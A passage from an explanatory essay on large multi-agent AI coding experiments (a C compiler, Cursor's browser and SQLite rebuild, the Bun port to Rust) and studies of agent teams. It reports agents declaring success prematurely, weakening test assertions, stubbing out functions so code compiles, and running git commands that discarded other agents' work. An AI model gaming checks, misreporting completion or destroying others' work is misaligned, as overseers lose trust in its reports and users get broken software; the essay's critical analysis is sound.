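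The compiler also accepts invalid programs. The compiler writer found that it allows arithmetic on whole structs and two variables with the same name in the same scope. He blames the training data, since nearly all published C code is valid. A simpler explanation is the format of the project's integration tests. Each test compiles and runs a program, then compares its output and exit code with the expected ones, so no test can check that the compiler rejects an invalid program.

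Speed was a bigger problem. harshanu.space built SQLite, a database program, with both compilers and ran 42 operations on each build. The results were the same, but the build from the agents' compiler took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for GCC's unoptimised build. One query accounts for nearly all of that time, taking 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without it, the slowdown is roughly tenfold.

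harshanu.space explains the slow query by code that is several times slower at each step, repeated a billion times. That can't be right, because the repetition would slow both versions equally, and GCC's version could not have done a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. A likelier explanation is a translation error that sends SQLite down a much longer route to the right answer. A test that compares answers cannot find such an error. Carlini had put an agent in charge of efficient output, but he does not mention any test with a required speed.

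The compiler offers several levels of optimisation, but they all produce the same result, according to its README. The compiler writer found code for an optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but the compiler did not perform it in his tests. Compiled programs give correct results either way, so catching this would require a test that checks the machine code.

harshanu.space also tried the kernel. All 2,844 C files compiled without an error, but linking them failed with about 40,000 errors. This doesn't disprove Carlini's result, because his demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, while this build allowed GCC only for the 16-bit code and for files already written in assembly. It does show how much the phrase "compiles Linux" depends on the help that GCC gives.

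The best-known review is Lattner's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner, who created the widely used C compiler Clang, was generally impressed and compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But he saw signs of "optimization toward passing tests rather than building general abstractions". For example, the optimiser reads back assembly text and edits it, whereas an experienced engineer would work on the compiler's internal representation of the program.

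Lattner's most serious criticism is his impression that the compiler doesn't process system headers properly and hard-codes the items its tests need. He expects this to keep the compiler from working well beyond those tests. The criticism may be too strong, because the error message in the failed greeting program came from line 34 of a system header, so the compiler was reading at least that one. His broader point about design is harder to dismiss, because none of the tests Carlini describes measure whether the code is easy to extend. That may be partly why late fixes kept breaking old features.

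Lattner also believes the agents in effect translated large parts of GCC and LLVM, another established compiler, from what the model had learned in training. The compiler writer searched for some of the code's comments elsewhere and found no copies, but translated code would not contain any. If Lattner is right, the same method could do worse on software with no well-known predecessor.

Carlini used to break into companies' products to test their security, and he worries about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. He warns that with autonomous agents "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done", although it rarely is.

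### Later projects with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the compiler experiment with a newer model. The closest is MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research organisations Epoch AI and METR in which agents must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original code. Held-out tests check whether the output matches exactly. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks. In one task, it rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists in 14 hours for $251. No model solved any of the largest tasks. When a model failed a task, its program still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. A program with a high pass rate may therefore be nearly finished, or the model may be unable to complete the rest.

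In October 2026, Gregory Kurtzer, a founder of the Linux distribution CentOS, announced a new kernel that runs existing Linux programs. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) that OpenAI's Codex wrote about 139,000 lines in 11 days for roughly $8,000, and compares the project with Carlini's compiler. Kurtzer used one continuous agent task instead of 16 agents. He set the architecture and acceptance tests and helped interpret failures, because he did not think the agent could do the work unguided. The kernel can start a full Linux system, but Kurtzer still calls it a research prototype in *Ginux*. It supports little hardware, and no outsider has audited its security.

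Anthropic has since used agents to rewrite the service through which other companies' programs reach Claude, and measured how often the new version matched the old one. menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API* reports that in April about 98% of the tests passed, but only about a quarter of the inputs compared gave the same result in both versions. The team also found that the ported tests contained more than 100 weakened assertions, which are the individual checks within a test.

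Much of this gap could arise even if no tests had been weakened, because small error rates compound here as they did over the forty tasks. A request that depends on 70 behaviours, each right 98% of the time, comes out right only 24% of the time. The weakened assertions are a separate problem, because an agent that can change both the program and its tests can raise the pass rate without improving the program.

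## Cursor's browser and SQLite experiments with separate planners and workers

Carlini's 16 agents could work without a manager because they had plenty of failing tests to fix. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, wanted to run hundreds of agents on one project. At that size, agents without a manager mostly got in each other's way, so Cursor had some agents only plan and others only carry out tasks. Its engineer Wilson Lin tried this on a web browser in January 2026 and, with a rebuilt harness, on a copy of the database program SQLite in July.

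The browser had no single score, so outsiders argued about how well it worked. The SQLite copy had one, which makes it better evidence, although Cursor did all the measuring itself.

### Twenty agents sharing one file

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin recounts starting with a single agent. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a browser and kept telling it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the project and repeatedly declared success when it was far from finished.

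He then had a group of agents with equal rank coordinate through one shared file. Each agent had to check the file to see what the others were doing, claim a task and update its status. He added a lock to keep two agents from claiming the same task. An agent took the lock, changed the file and released the lock, while the others waited.

Some agents held the lock too long or didn't release it. Others failed while holding it, or changed the file without taking the lock at all. In Cursor's January article, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

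Next he replaced the lock with a rule that any agent could read the file at any time, but an agent's change would fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it. If two agents saw the same free task and one claimed it, the other's claim would fail and it would have to read the file again. This ended most of the waiting. But the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the browser as a whole. They could work for a long time without making progress.

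The compiler agents also had equal rank, but their tests gave them hundreds of small jobs, so an agent that picked the next obvious one usually did useful work. In a browser, someone has to decide how the layout code and the JavaScript engine will fit together, and no agent took on that decision.

### Planners, workers and a judge

In the system Cursor presented in January, planners explored the code and created tasks. Workers each took one task, finished it and uploaded the result. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project should continue, and the next cycle began with fresh context windows.

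Lin's follow-up article describes several versions of this. In an early one, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and a lead agent called the executor handed out the tasks. The slowest worker held up everyone else, and the plan could not change until the next cycle. Lin then merged the planner with the executor and removed the judge. The merged agent had about ten jobs, including planning, reviewing code, merging changes and deciding when the project was done. It started to pause at random, stop its workers, write code itself and declare the project finished too early.

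The final design went back to narrow roles, still without a judge. A root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It starts a subplanner for any part that is big enough, and subplanners can start their own. A worker is given only its own task. When it finishes, it writes a hand-off note covering the work, any problems or doubts, and any departures from the instructions, and the harness sends the note to the planner that requested the task. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview about the browser, shows one such tree, in which nine planners and 111 active workers were handling only CSS, the rules that control how a page looks.

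A tree also keeps the number of working relationships small. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 190 for 20 agents and almost two million for the 2,000 that Lin says were running at the peak. If every agent except the root reports to one planner, 2,000 agents need only 1,999 links.

Lin also removed an "integrator" role that checked and merged every worker's output, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. He wrote in January that workers could already handle conflicts themselves, but by July he had changed his mind.

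People could not steer a run once it had started, only stop it. They influenced runs mainly through the instructions, which Lin rewrote between runs. Small differences in wording had large effects. For example, planners created only a few tasks when told to "generate many tasks", but became much more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100.

### Code that often did not compile

The agents worked on the browser, called FastRender, for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. At their peak, they made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour.

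To keep up this pace, Lin let the agents commit code with errors. When he had required every commit to be perfect, one typing mistake could stop the whole project. Workers abandoned their tasks to fix it, and many overwrote each other's repairs. With the looser rule, agents introduced small errors that other agents fixed a few commits later. Lin told Willison that the error rate stayed stable and errors did not accumulate.

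But even a low, stable error rate can leave a program broken nearly all the time. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits per hour, 1% of them stop the code from compiling, and each break takes half an hour on average to repair. There will be about five unrepaired breaks on average (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5). If breaks occur independently, the chance of finding none at a given moment is e^−5, or less than 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how Lin could be right about the error rate even if nobody could build the browser.

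Two days after Cursor's announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the browser's current version failed to compile, with 34 errors. Cursor's own CI was failing, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. The critic concluded that the browser had apparently never built, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because at the agents' peak rate 100 commits covered only six minutes of work. The complaint that Cursor had not identified a working version was fair.

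Wilson Lin replied on the discussion site Hacker News that the repository was a live experiment. He wrote that the harness could leave it incomplete for a while, and that this had happened when the article came out. He had since merged a newer version that fixed the build. Another commenter asked what he had done to make it compile and who had made certain commits. These were reasonable questions, because the project was supposed to run without human help.

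The repaired version partly worked. Willison (2026) built it on his own computer and describes the result in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a blog post named after Lin's article. Google's home page looked mostly right, except for unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. In Lin's demonstration a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but a little slow. JavaScript did not run because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing the engine.

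Lin suggests in a follow-up article that a fast-moving, slightly faulty project needs a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly copies the code and repairs it for release. If Cursor had announced a browser built from such a branch, critics could have argued about its quality instead of whether it existed.

### How much the agents wrote themselves

Critics also questioned whether the browser was new. Hacker News commenter nindalf quoted Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser had over three million lines of code, a rendering engine written "from scratch" and its own JavaScript engine. nindalf then listed outside components that the project depended on, including HTML and CSS parsers from the existing browser engine Servo and bindings for the ready-made JavaScript engine QuickJS.

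Lin conceded that the agents could have written some of these parts, but he denied that they had only combined other people's code. He wrote that page layout, drawing, text handling and a JavaScript engine were all under development in the project. Another commenter found that most of the layout code was original, apart from a library called Taffy that handled two common layout methods. The glitches Willison saw also suggest that the browser was not just a wrapper around an established engine.

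The agents chose almost all the outside components themselves. Lin told Willison that one agent added QuickJS instead of waiting for others to finish the browser's own engine. The instructions asked for a browser from scratch but didn't specify which libraries were allowed. A later run had a list of forbidden libraries, and Lin reports that this solved the problem. The guesthouse owner's outline had the same kind of gap with "March bookings", but here it affected the work of hundreds of agents.

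R&D World counted 3.16 million lines of Rust, including copied libraries, test files and the agents' scratch work. Willison put the agents' own code at about 1.6 million lines. Neither count measures how well the browser works.

Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of Servo, gave the harshest verdict on the design, calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti", according to R&D World. Writing as polyglotfacto, he gives an example from the loop that redraws the page. The HTML standard treats redrawing as a task, and after every task the browser has to run certain small jobs that are waiting. The agents' code did not treat redrawing as a normal task. He thinks experts must design the architecture and review each area regularly, and that a judge agent can't replace them. Lin partly agrees. He admits that an earlier version settled on an architecture that could never have grown into a full browser, though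 he blames his instructions.

embedding-shapes then built a browser with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, this took three days and 20,000 lines, about an eightieth of FastRender's size. It displayed HTML and CSS pages without any outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system for images and text. It was probably less ambitious than FastRender, and a person guided the agent throughout, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, much of what people saw in Cursor's demonstration did not require a swarm.

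Cursor never claimed the browser was ready for use. Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he would not replace Chrome with it. Lin was studying the harness, and a browser was a poor way to measure it because nobody could say how finished the browser was.

### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

For the July test, Lin chose a job that the January harness had struggled with. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents had to write a version of SQLite in Rust using only its 835-page manual. They had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program or the internet.

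Cursor scored each new database by the share of queries it answered correctly in sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project with millions of queries and known answers. Cursor did not tell the agents that the suite existed, so it served as a held-out test. After each run, people also checked the code for cheating and for parts the agents had neglected.

Lin ran the old and new harnesses with the same four model combinations and the same time limit. He gives conflict and commit figures only for Grok 4.5, whose run on the old harness went so badly that he paused it before the two-hour mark.

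| Measure | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, all combinations | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Commits in about two hours, Grok 4.5 | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts, Grok 4.5 | Over 70,000 before the pause | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, Fable 5 as planner | 64,305 | 9,908 |
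| Lines of engine code, Opus 4.8 as planner | 19,013 | 4,645 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines and someone has to reconcile the versions. The old Grok run had more than one conflict per commit, so its agents were probably mostly undoing or redoing each other's work. In January, Lin had told Willison that most commits caused no conflicts. Both could be true because the models and projects differed, but the comparison shows that the January harness did not reliably prevent conflicts.

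Some of the improvement came from making fewer commits, since the new run made about one for every 70 in the old run. If it kept that pace for four hours, it made roughly 2,000 commits, so "fewer than a thousand" conflicts could still mean almost one for every two commits. Lin also says that the new system peaks at about 1,000 commits per second, and that Cursor had to build its own version-control system to handle them. The Grok run made about 1,000 commits in two hours, so that peak must come from other work.

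After four hours, the best run with the old harness scored higher than the worst run with the new one. Every run with the new harness later reached 100%. The old harness also reached 100% with Fable 5 as planner, and 97% with Opus 4.8. So with a strong planner and enough time, the old harness could do nearly as well on the test. The two harnesses differed more in how much code they needed.

Shorter code is usually easier to maintain, but 4,645 lines is fewer than six per page of the manual, so I doubt that a perfect score means the agents implemented everything the manual describes. The suite compares answers to queries, so it would not detect a database that loses data in a power cut or one that takes hours to find the right answer, as SQLite did when compiled with Carlini's compiler.

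The models may also have learned about SQLite in training, because its source code and test suite are public, even though both were withheld during the run. SQLite has a detailed manual and millions of answered questions, which few other projects have. Lin picked a task on which the old harness had done badly, so the comparison may overstate the new one's advantage.

### Duplicated designs and crowded files

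Two planners can end up deciding the same question separately. Suppose one planner handles sorting query results and another handles indexes, which are lists that help a database find rows quickly. Both need a rule for whether the number 10 comes before the word "apple". If their workers write different rules, each piece of code can still pass its own tests, but a query may return rows in a different order once someone adds an index.

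Lin calls this "split-brain design". The old Grok run contained three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. In the new harness, planners must make design decisions themselves instead of leaving them to workers, and they must not assign the same decision to two branches of the tree.

Sometimes two planners that know about each other disagree and keep reversing each other's changes to the same files. Merging their code doesn't help, because they will disagree again on the next task. The new harness has agents write each decision in a shared design document. Code that depends on a decision contains a reference to the document, and the compiler checks that reference. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them, and the result is passed through the references to the code that relies on it. In the sorting example, "numbers come before text" would be written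 in one place, and the code for both indexes and sorting would refer to it.

Lin also reversed his January view of merge conflicts. Workers turned out to be bad at resolving them, usually overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own. A neutral agent now settles each conflict. Unlike the old integrator, it handles only conflicts, so other work does not have to wait for it.

Some files had frequent conflicts because many agents each added a little code to them and no agent was responsible for their size. In the old Grok run, 1,173 agents worked on a single file. Workers can now flag a file as too large, and the harness then blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.

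Other agents were too careful. Lin thinks models have learned from working alongside people not to touch the central parts of a program, even when those parts need to change. He therefore let agents deliberately break other code by changing central code outside their task, as long as they left a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then fails to compile, and each agent that meets the error can read the comment and adapt its own part. This works in Rust, whose compiler catches many such mismatches, but it would be riskier in a language where they appear only when the program runs.

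The new harness also has a shared folder of notes, the "Field Guide", whose index every agent receives when it starts. The agents decide what to put in it, within a line limit, and Lin wants them to record mainly what surprised them. He calls the early results promising but gives no measurements.

### Reviewers with different information

In January, Lin had removed the judge and the integrator to keep the system simple. The July harness had several kinds of reviewer agent. Some saw everything the worker had done, including its reasoning, while others saw only the finished change or only the project's code. Lin also tried running reviewers on different models. No single kind caught every problem, but together they caught more, and he suspects this contributed a lot to the quality of the runs.

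In the forty-task project from the first section, the worker gets 2% of the tasks wrong, and half of those errors lie in shared blind spots. Adding a second identical reviewer raised the chance of a flawless result only from 64% to 67%. If the second reviewer instead catches half of the errors in the first one's blind spots and 90% of the other errors the first one missed, the failure rate per task falls to 0.02 × (0.25 + 0.005), or 0.51%, and the chance of a flawless project rises to about 82%.

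Reviewers given different information should catch different mistakes. One that reads the worker's reasoning might detect that the worker misunderstood the task, but the reasoning could also sway its judgment, which is why Prabaker's team withheld the reasoning from its evaluator. Showing a reviewer only the code avoids that risk but may leave out what the worker was supposed to do. Combining the two kinds of reviewer plausibly helps, but Cursor has not published how many errors each kind found.

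### What each mix of models cost

Because planning and execution are separate, they can run on different models. Lin formally tested four combinations. He also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each without a second model, but graded those runs only informally. The cost range in Cursor's text, $1,339 to $10,565, covers only the formal tests. The chart in the same article also includes the two informal runs, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists all six costs.

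| Planner | Worker | Total cost | Graded formally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | Yes |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | No |

According to Lin, only a few moments in a large project need a very capable model, mainly when a planner divides up the work and makes design decisions. After that, a cheaper model can follow detailed instructions. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most, so the worker model's price affects the total cost more than the planner model's.

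The costs he gives for two of the runs show this. In the GPT-5.5 run, the workers cost $9,373, which leaves $1,192 for planning. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, the workers cost $411 and planning cost $928. Planning costs were similar in both runs, but the workers cost about 23 times as much in the GPT-5.5 run.

The Decoder attributes the difference in cost almost entirely to model prices, but the token counts in its article suggest that token use also mattered. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus–Composer run used 2.6 billion. If workers used 90% of the tokens in both runs, the GPT-5.5 workers cost about four times as much per token and used almost six times as many. The lower price alone would then have cut the workers' bill to about a quarter, or roughly $2,300, and the lower token use brought it down to $411. Cursor ran each combination only once,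 so nobody knows how much the token count would vary between runs.

The run with the more expensive planner cost more overall. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens that its planning bill was slightly smaller. However, the workers following its plans used several times as many tokens as the workers under Opus. Subtracting the planning bill from the total shows that Fable's workers cost at least $1,306, over three times as much as Opus's. Perhaps Fable's shorter plans left more for the workers to figure out, or this run was unlucky.

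The Grok 4.5 run counts against the argument that the roles need different models, because one fairly cheap model did both jobs for $1,928, less than the Fable–Composer pair cost. Cursor did not test Composer 2.5 as its own planner, so how much the strong planner added is unknown. Composer is also a capable model, with benchmark results close to those of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The experiment therefore supports using a cheap, capable worker more than a weak one.

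Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. Composer is its own model, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model too, since Cursor's parent company now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Lin had meant to include the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but its agents went into runaway spirals under this harness and he had no time to adjust the instructions. Cursor published only the code from the informally graded run with Opus 4.8 alone, so outsiders can't inspect what the $1,339 combination produced. Lin wrote that the published code looked great at a glance but that Cursor had not analysed it closely.

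The idea of using one model to think and another to write predates Cursor's experiments. In September 2024, the open-source coding tool Aider introduced an "architect" model that described how to solve a problem and an "editor" model that turned the description into changes to files. The split was needed mainly because some models reasoned well but made mistakes in the strict format Aider required for edits. The person still asked for one change at a time. By January 2026, Cursor was choosing models by role and had found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, a model specially trained for coding. In the July runs, the person supplied only the manual and an instruction to implement it, and saving money had become a main reason for the split.

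### When several agents do better than one

Cursor published no graded run of a single agent with the same task and budget as the swarm. Other researchers have made similar comparisons on smaller tasks and often find that a single agent does as well or better.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models and giving each arrangement about the same amount of computation. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

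Their records of the runs explain the difference. For a question about a merger, one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third considers the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stones into place and crafts the wall. The team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. The agents then used much of their limited budget on messages.

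Results were closer in software repair, where single agents solved 52.2% of the problems and centrally coordinated teams 50.6%. With 20 problems for each of eight models, that gap amounts to two or three problems out of 160. Teams whose members never communicated did worst, at 44.4%. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best.

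They also report that errors grew 17-fold in uncoordinated teams, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not how often tasks failed. Teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

Agents that change the same code have more difficulty. *CooperBench* (2026) gave two agents one feature each in the same project, where their changes could conflict. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. This resembles Lin's first experiments with agents of equal rank. The *CooperBench* comparison did not include his later remedies, in which a planner separates the tasks and a third agent resolves conflicts.

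Adding more agents can also make a team worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy rose and then fell as the number of agents increased. Token use grew with the square of that number, so doubling the agents meant using about four times as many tokens. Extra agents mostly made results worse on logic and abstract algebra, because conflicting steps from different agents disrupt a chain of reasoning.

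Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by having between 1 and 32 agents build small web applications. They found an optimum of about eight. But they measured total tokens divided by the number of agents, which is a poor guide to whether a team is worth having. If one agent used a million tokens and eight used four million, the average would fall by half while the total quadrupled. In their experiments the total rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent was always cheapest. Choosing a team size would also require knowing how good the applications were and how long each team took.

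None of these studies tested a job as large as a browser or a database. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, and fixing the budget rules out the main attraction of a swarm, that a person can spend ten times as much to finish sooner. Lin thinks the benefit comes less from speed than from memory. A single agent must keep both the overall goal and the current detail in its context window, and on a long job it loses track of one or the other. A planner that never writes code has room for the goal. This could explain why teams do worse than single agents on short tasks but help on long ones, but nobody has yet tested it by giving one agent and a swarm the same long project and the same budget.

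Where teams do fail, the causes look much like Cursor's. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, began from the observation that teams of agents often score little better than single agents on standard tests. They examined seven widely used systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* is based on more than 1,600 records of agents at work. The types belong to three broad groups, and the Cursor experiments contain an example of each:

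- Poor specification: Lin asked for a browser from scratch without naming the libraries that the agents could not use.
- Agents working at cross purposes: planners on the old SQLite run set up three packages for the same language.
- Weak checking: agents kept adding to a browser that did not compile.

A better model might make fewer of these mistakes, but even a very capable worker cannot know about a decision that another agent never wrote down, or about a library that the person meant to forbid but didn't.

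## Porting Bun from Zig to Rust from a written guide

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner gave agents the job of porting Bun, a working program of 535,496 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust. They had little left to design, unlike Lin's agents, which had to design a browser and a database themselves. Sumner's agents could copy from the original program, and he gave them a written guide on how to do it.

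Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser. JavaScript is the main language of web pages. Bun also installs the packages these programs need, combines their files and runs their tests. Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in the language Zig. By July 2026, Bun had over 22 million downloads a month. Claude Code runs on it, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025.

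Sumner works for Anthropic, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. He discloses both facts in the first paragraph of *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Most of the published figures about the port come from him.

### Memory errors in the old version

A program takes memory from the computer as needed and has to return it afterwards. If it doesn't, it gradually uses up the machine's memory, which is called a leak. If it returns memory too early and keeps using it, it may read or overwrite whatever is stored there next. Returning the same memory twice can also crash the program.

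JavaScript frees memory automatically, while Zig leaves this to the programmer. Bun mixes the two, so its programmers have to work out which side must free each piece of data that passes between them. Sumner lists 13 fixes from the last Zig release as a small sample of the resulting bugs. He doesn't blame Zig, because few programs need this mixture.

A Zig programmer writes a cleanup instruction at each place that needs one. Rust lets the programmer define the cleanup once for each type of data, and runs it whenever the program has finished with a piece of that data. Rust's compiler also rejects many programs that would use memory after freeing it. The main exception is code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer does part of this checking. Bun needs `unsafe` code to work with libraries written in C and C++.

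Sumner had planned to stay with Zig and enforce stricter coding rules. He estimated that porting Bun by hand would take three engineers a year, during which they could not fix bugs or add features. Instead, he decided to spend a week testing whether the new model could do the port.

### A 600-line guide and a table of memory rules

He first decided to port the whole program at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the two languages. He also wanted the Rust code to resemble the Zig code closely, even where a Rust programmer would write it differently, so that his team would recognise it and could improve it later.

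Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a file called `PORTING.md`. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, describes it as 600 lines long and quotes some of its rules:

- Do not use Rust's usual tools for files and networks, because Bun has its own.
- Do not use Rust's built-in way of writing functions that wait for something. Keep the structure of the Zig code.
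- If Rust's memory rules make a direct translation impossible, rearrange the steps and leave a note for whoever later compares the two versions.

The last rule specified what agents should do when they couldn't follow the guide exactly. The guesthouse owner's outline had no similar rule for a stay that crosses the end of a month.

Rajasekaran kept technical detail out of his plans. Sumner's guide was mostly technical detail, and a mistake in it could have spread to 1,448 files. But Sumner knew the program well, the original Zig code showed what each file had to do, and he tested the guide before relying on it.

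The Zig code often didn't state which part of the program was responsible for each piece of memory, so a list of patterns could not settle this. Sumner had agents trace how the program used every field of every data structure. For difficult fields, an agent proposed a rule and two reviewers looked for faults in it. A network connection, for example, might belong to the request that opened it, or the request might only borrow it from another part of the program. The agents saved the rules in a table, `LIFETIMES.tsv`, for the workers to consult. Reviewer agents then checked the guide and the table for contradictions, and Sumner read over the result.

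A trial on three files came next. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, and two reviewers compared it with the Zig file and checked that it followed the guide and the table. A fourth agent applied their corrections.

### Reviewers that saw only the change

The same loop continued through the rest of the port:

1. A worker completes a task from the list.
2. Two reviewers, each with a fresh context window, look for reasons why the change is wrong.
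3. Another agent applies their findings.
4. The harness starts the next task.

Sumner compares the worker to a programmer who wants a change accepted and may therefore overlook its faults. The models in Rajasekaran's tests similarly praised their own work. Sumner gave the reviewers the change without the worker's reasoning and told them to assume the change was wrong. In the trial, the reviewers also had to see the Zig file to judge whether the translation matched it.

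One bug they caught involved a pipe, a channel through which Bun exchanges data with another program. Bun closes pipes through a C library called libuv, which finishes the job a moment after Bun calls it and then runs a function that frees the pipe's memory. The worker had passed the pipe to libuv correctly, but Rust's automatic cleanup freed the memory as soon as that piece of code ended. The library would have kept using the freed memory, and the closing function would then have freed it a second time.

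In this case, Rust's automatic cleanup caused the kind of error the port was meant to prevent. The compiler accepted the code because it could not check what the C library would do later. A reviewer spotted the problem, and the fix was to switch off automatic cleanup for that pipe.

A reviewer with little context could find this bug because it was visible in a few lines of code to anyone who knew how libuv closes a pipe. A mistake that depends on a distant part of the program would be harder to see. Sumner shows three bugs that reviewers caught and says there were many more, but he does not report how many they missed or how often they objected to correct code.

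### Agents that undid each other's work

After the trial, Sumner started the loop on all 1,448 files. About two minutes later, the agents began to interfere with each other through Git because they were working in the same folder. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes, including the other agents'. Another ran `git stash pop`, which restores stashed changes. Then an agent ran `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to the files Git tracks.

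A programmer working alone might have good reason to use any of these commands. Carlini avoided this problem by giving each agent its own copy of the code, but Bun's repository was too large for 64 copies to fit on the disk. Sumner instead had Claude add a workflow rule allowing agents to use Git only to commit specific files. He also banned slow commands, including the one that compiles the code. To speed up the work, he later divided it among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each.

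At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines per minute. Gergely says the translation took about two days. Two reviewers had checked every line, but Sumner writes that "absolutely none of it worked yet."

### 16,000 compiler errors as a list of tasks

The Zig version of Bun compiled as one unit. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 units, called crates, so that it would compile faster. Rust does not allow two crates to depend on each other, but much of Bun's code had circular dependencies of this kind. One workflow decided where the code should go, and another moved it. After that, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

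Each error came with a file, a line and a reason, so the errors could serve as a task list. For each crate, the harness ran the compiler's checks once, saved the errors and handed them out by file. The 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four, with one agent fixing errors, two reviewing and one applying corrections. Gergely reports that this stage took about 12 hours, mostly while Sumner's team slept. Each fixing agent had about 1,000 errors, or one every 43 seconds. One correction can clear several errors, so the agents probably had more time than that for each correction.

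Sumner had asked the agents to get all the crates to compile. Some agents did so by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which have the right name but do none of the work. This is a form of test gaming in which the compiler is the test. If the guesthouse's export function were empty, the website would still compile, but the owner could not download any bookings.

The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He reports that within a few hours the agents had stopped leaving stand-ins and writing these comments.

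Once the code compiled, Sumner asked only that Bun print its version number. At first the parts would not link into one program, and once they did, the program crashed on startup. The agents fixed Bun's commands one at a time and then moved on to its test suite. Sumner's team had written the tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions.

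Some tests used every available network connection or started 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times. When the suite first ran in CI, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 failed. On 14 May, all tests passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the port.

### Changing the instructions instead of the code

Sumner generally responded to a mistake by changing the process that had produced it. If he had corrected only the affected lines, the agents could have repeated the mistake in the next file.

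| Problem | Sumner's correction |
|---|---|
| Agents discarded each other's changes | A rule against all Git commands except those that commit specific files |
| Agents left empty functions | A rule for reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long explanations |
| Tests used up memory and processing power | Limits enforced by the operating system |

If agents made the same mistake in 5% of the files, a person would have to find and repair about 72 files by hand, and the agents would keep repeating the mistake until someone changed their instructions. The new instructions wouldn't fix the earlier files unless the agents went over them again.

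The corrections also differ in strength, because an agent can ignore an instruction about Git but not a limit that the operating system enforces. Sumner says the tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", though even the stronger isolation did not stop all the crashes.

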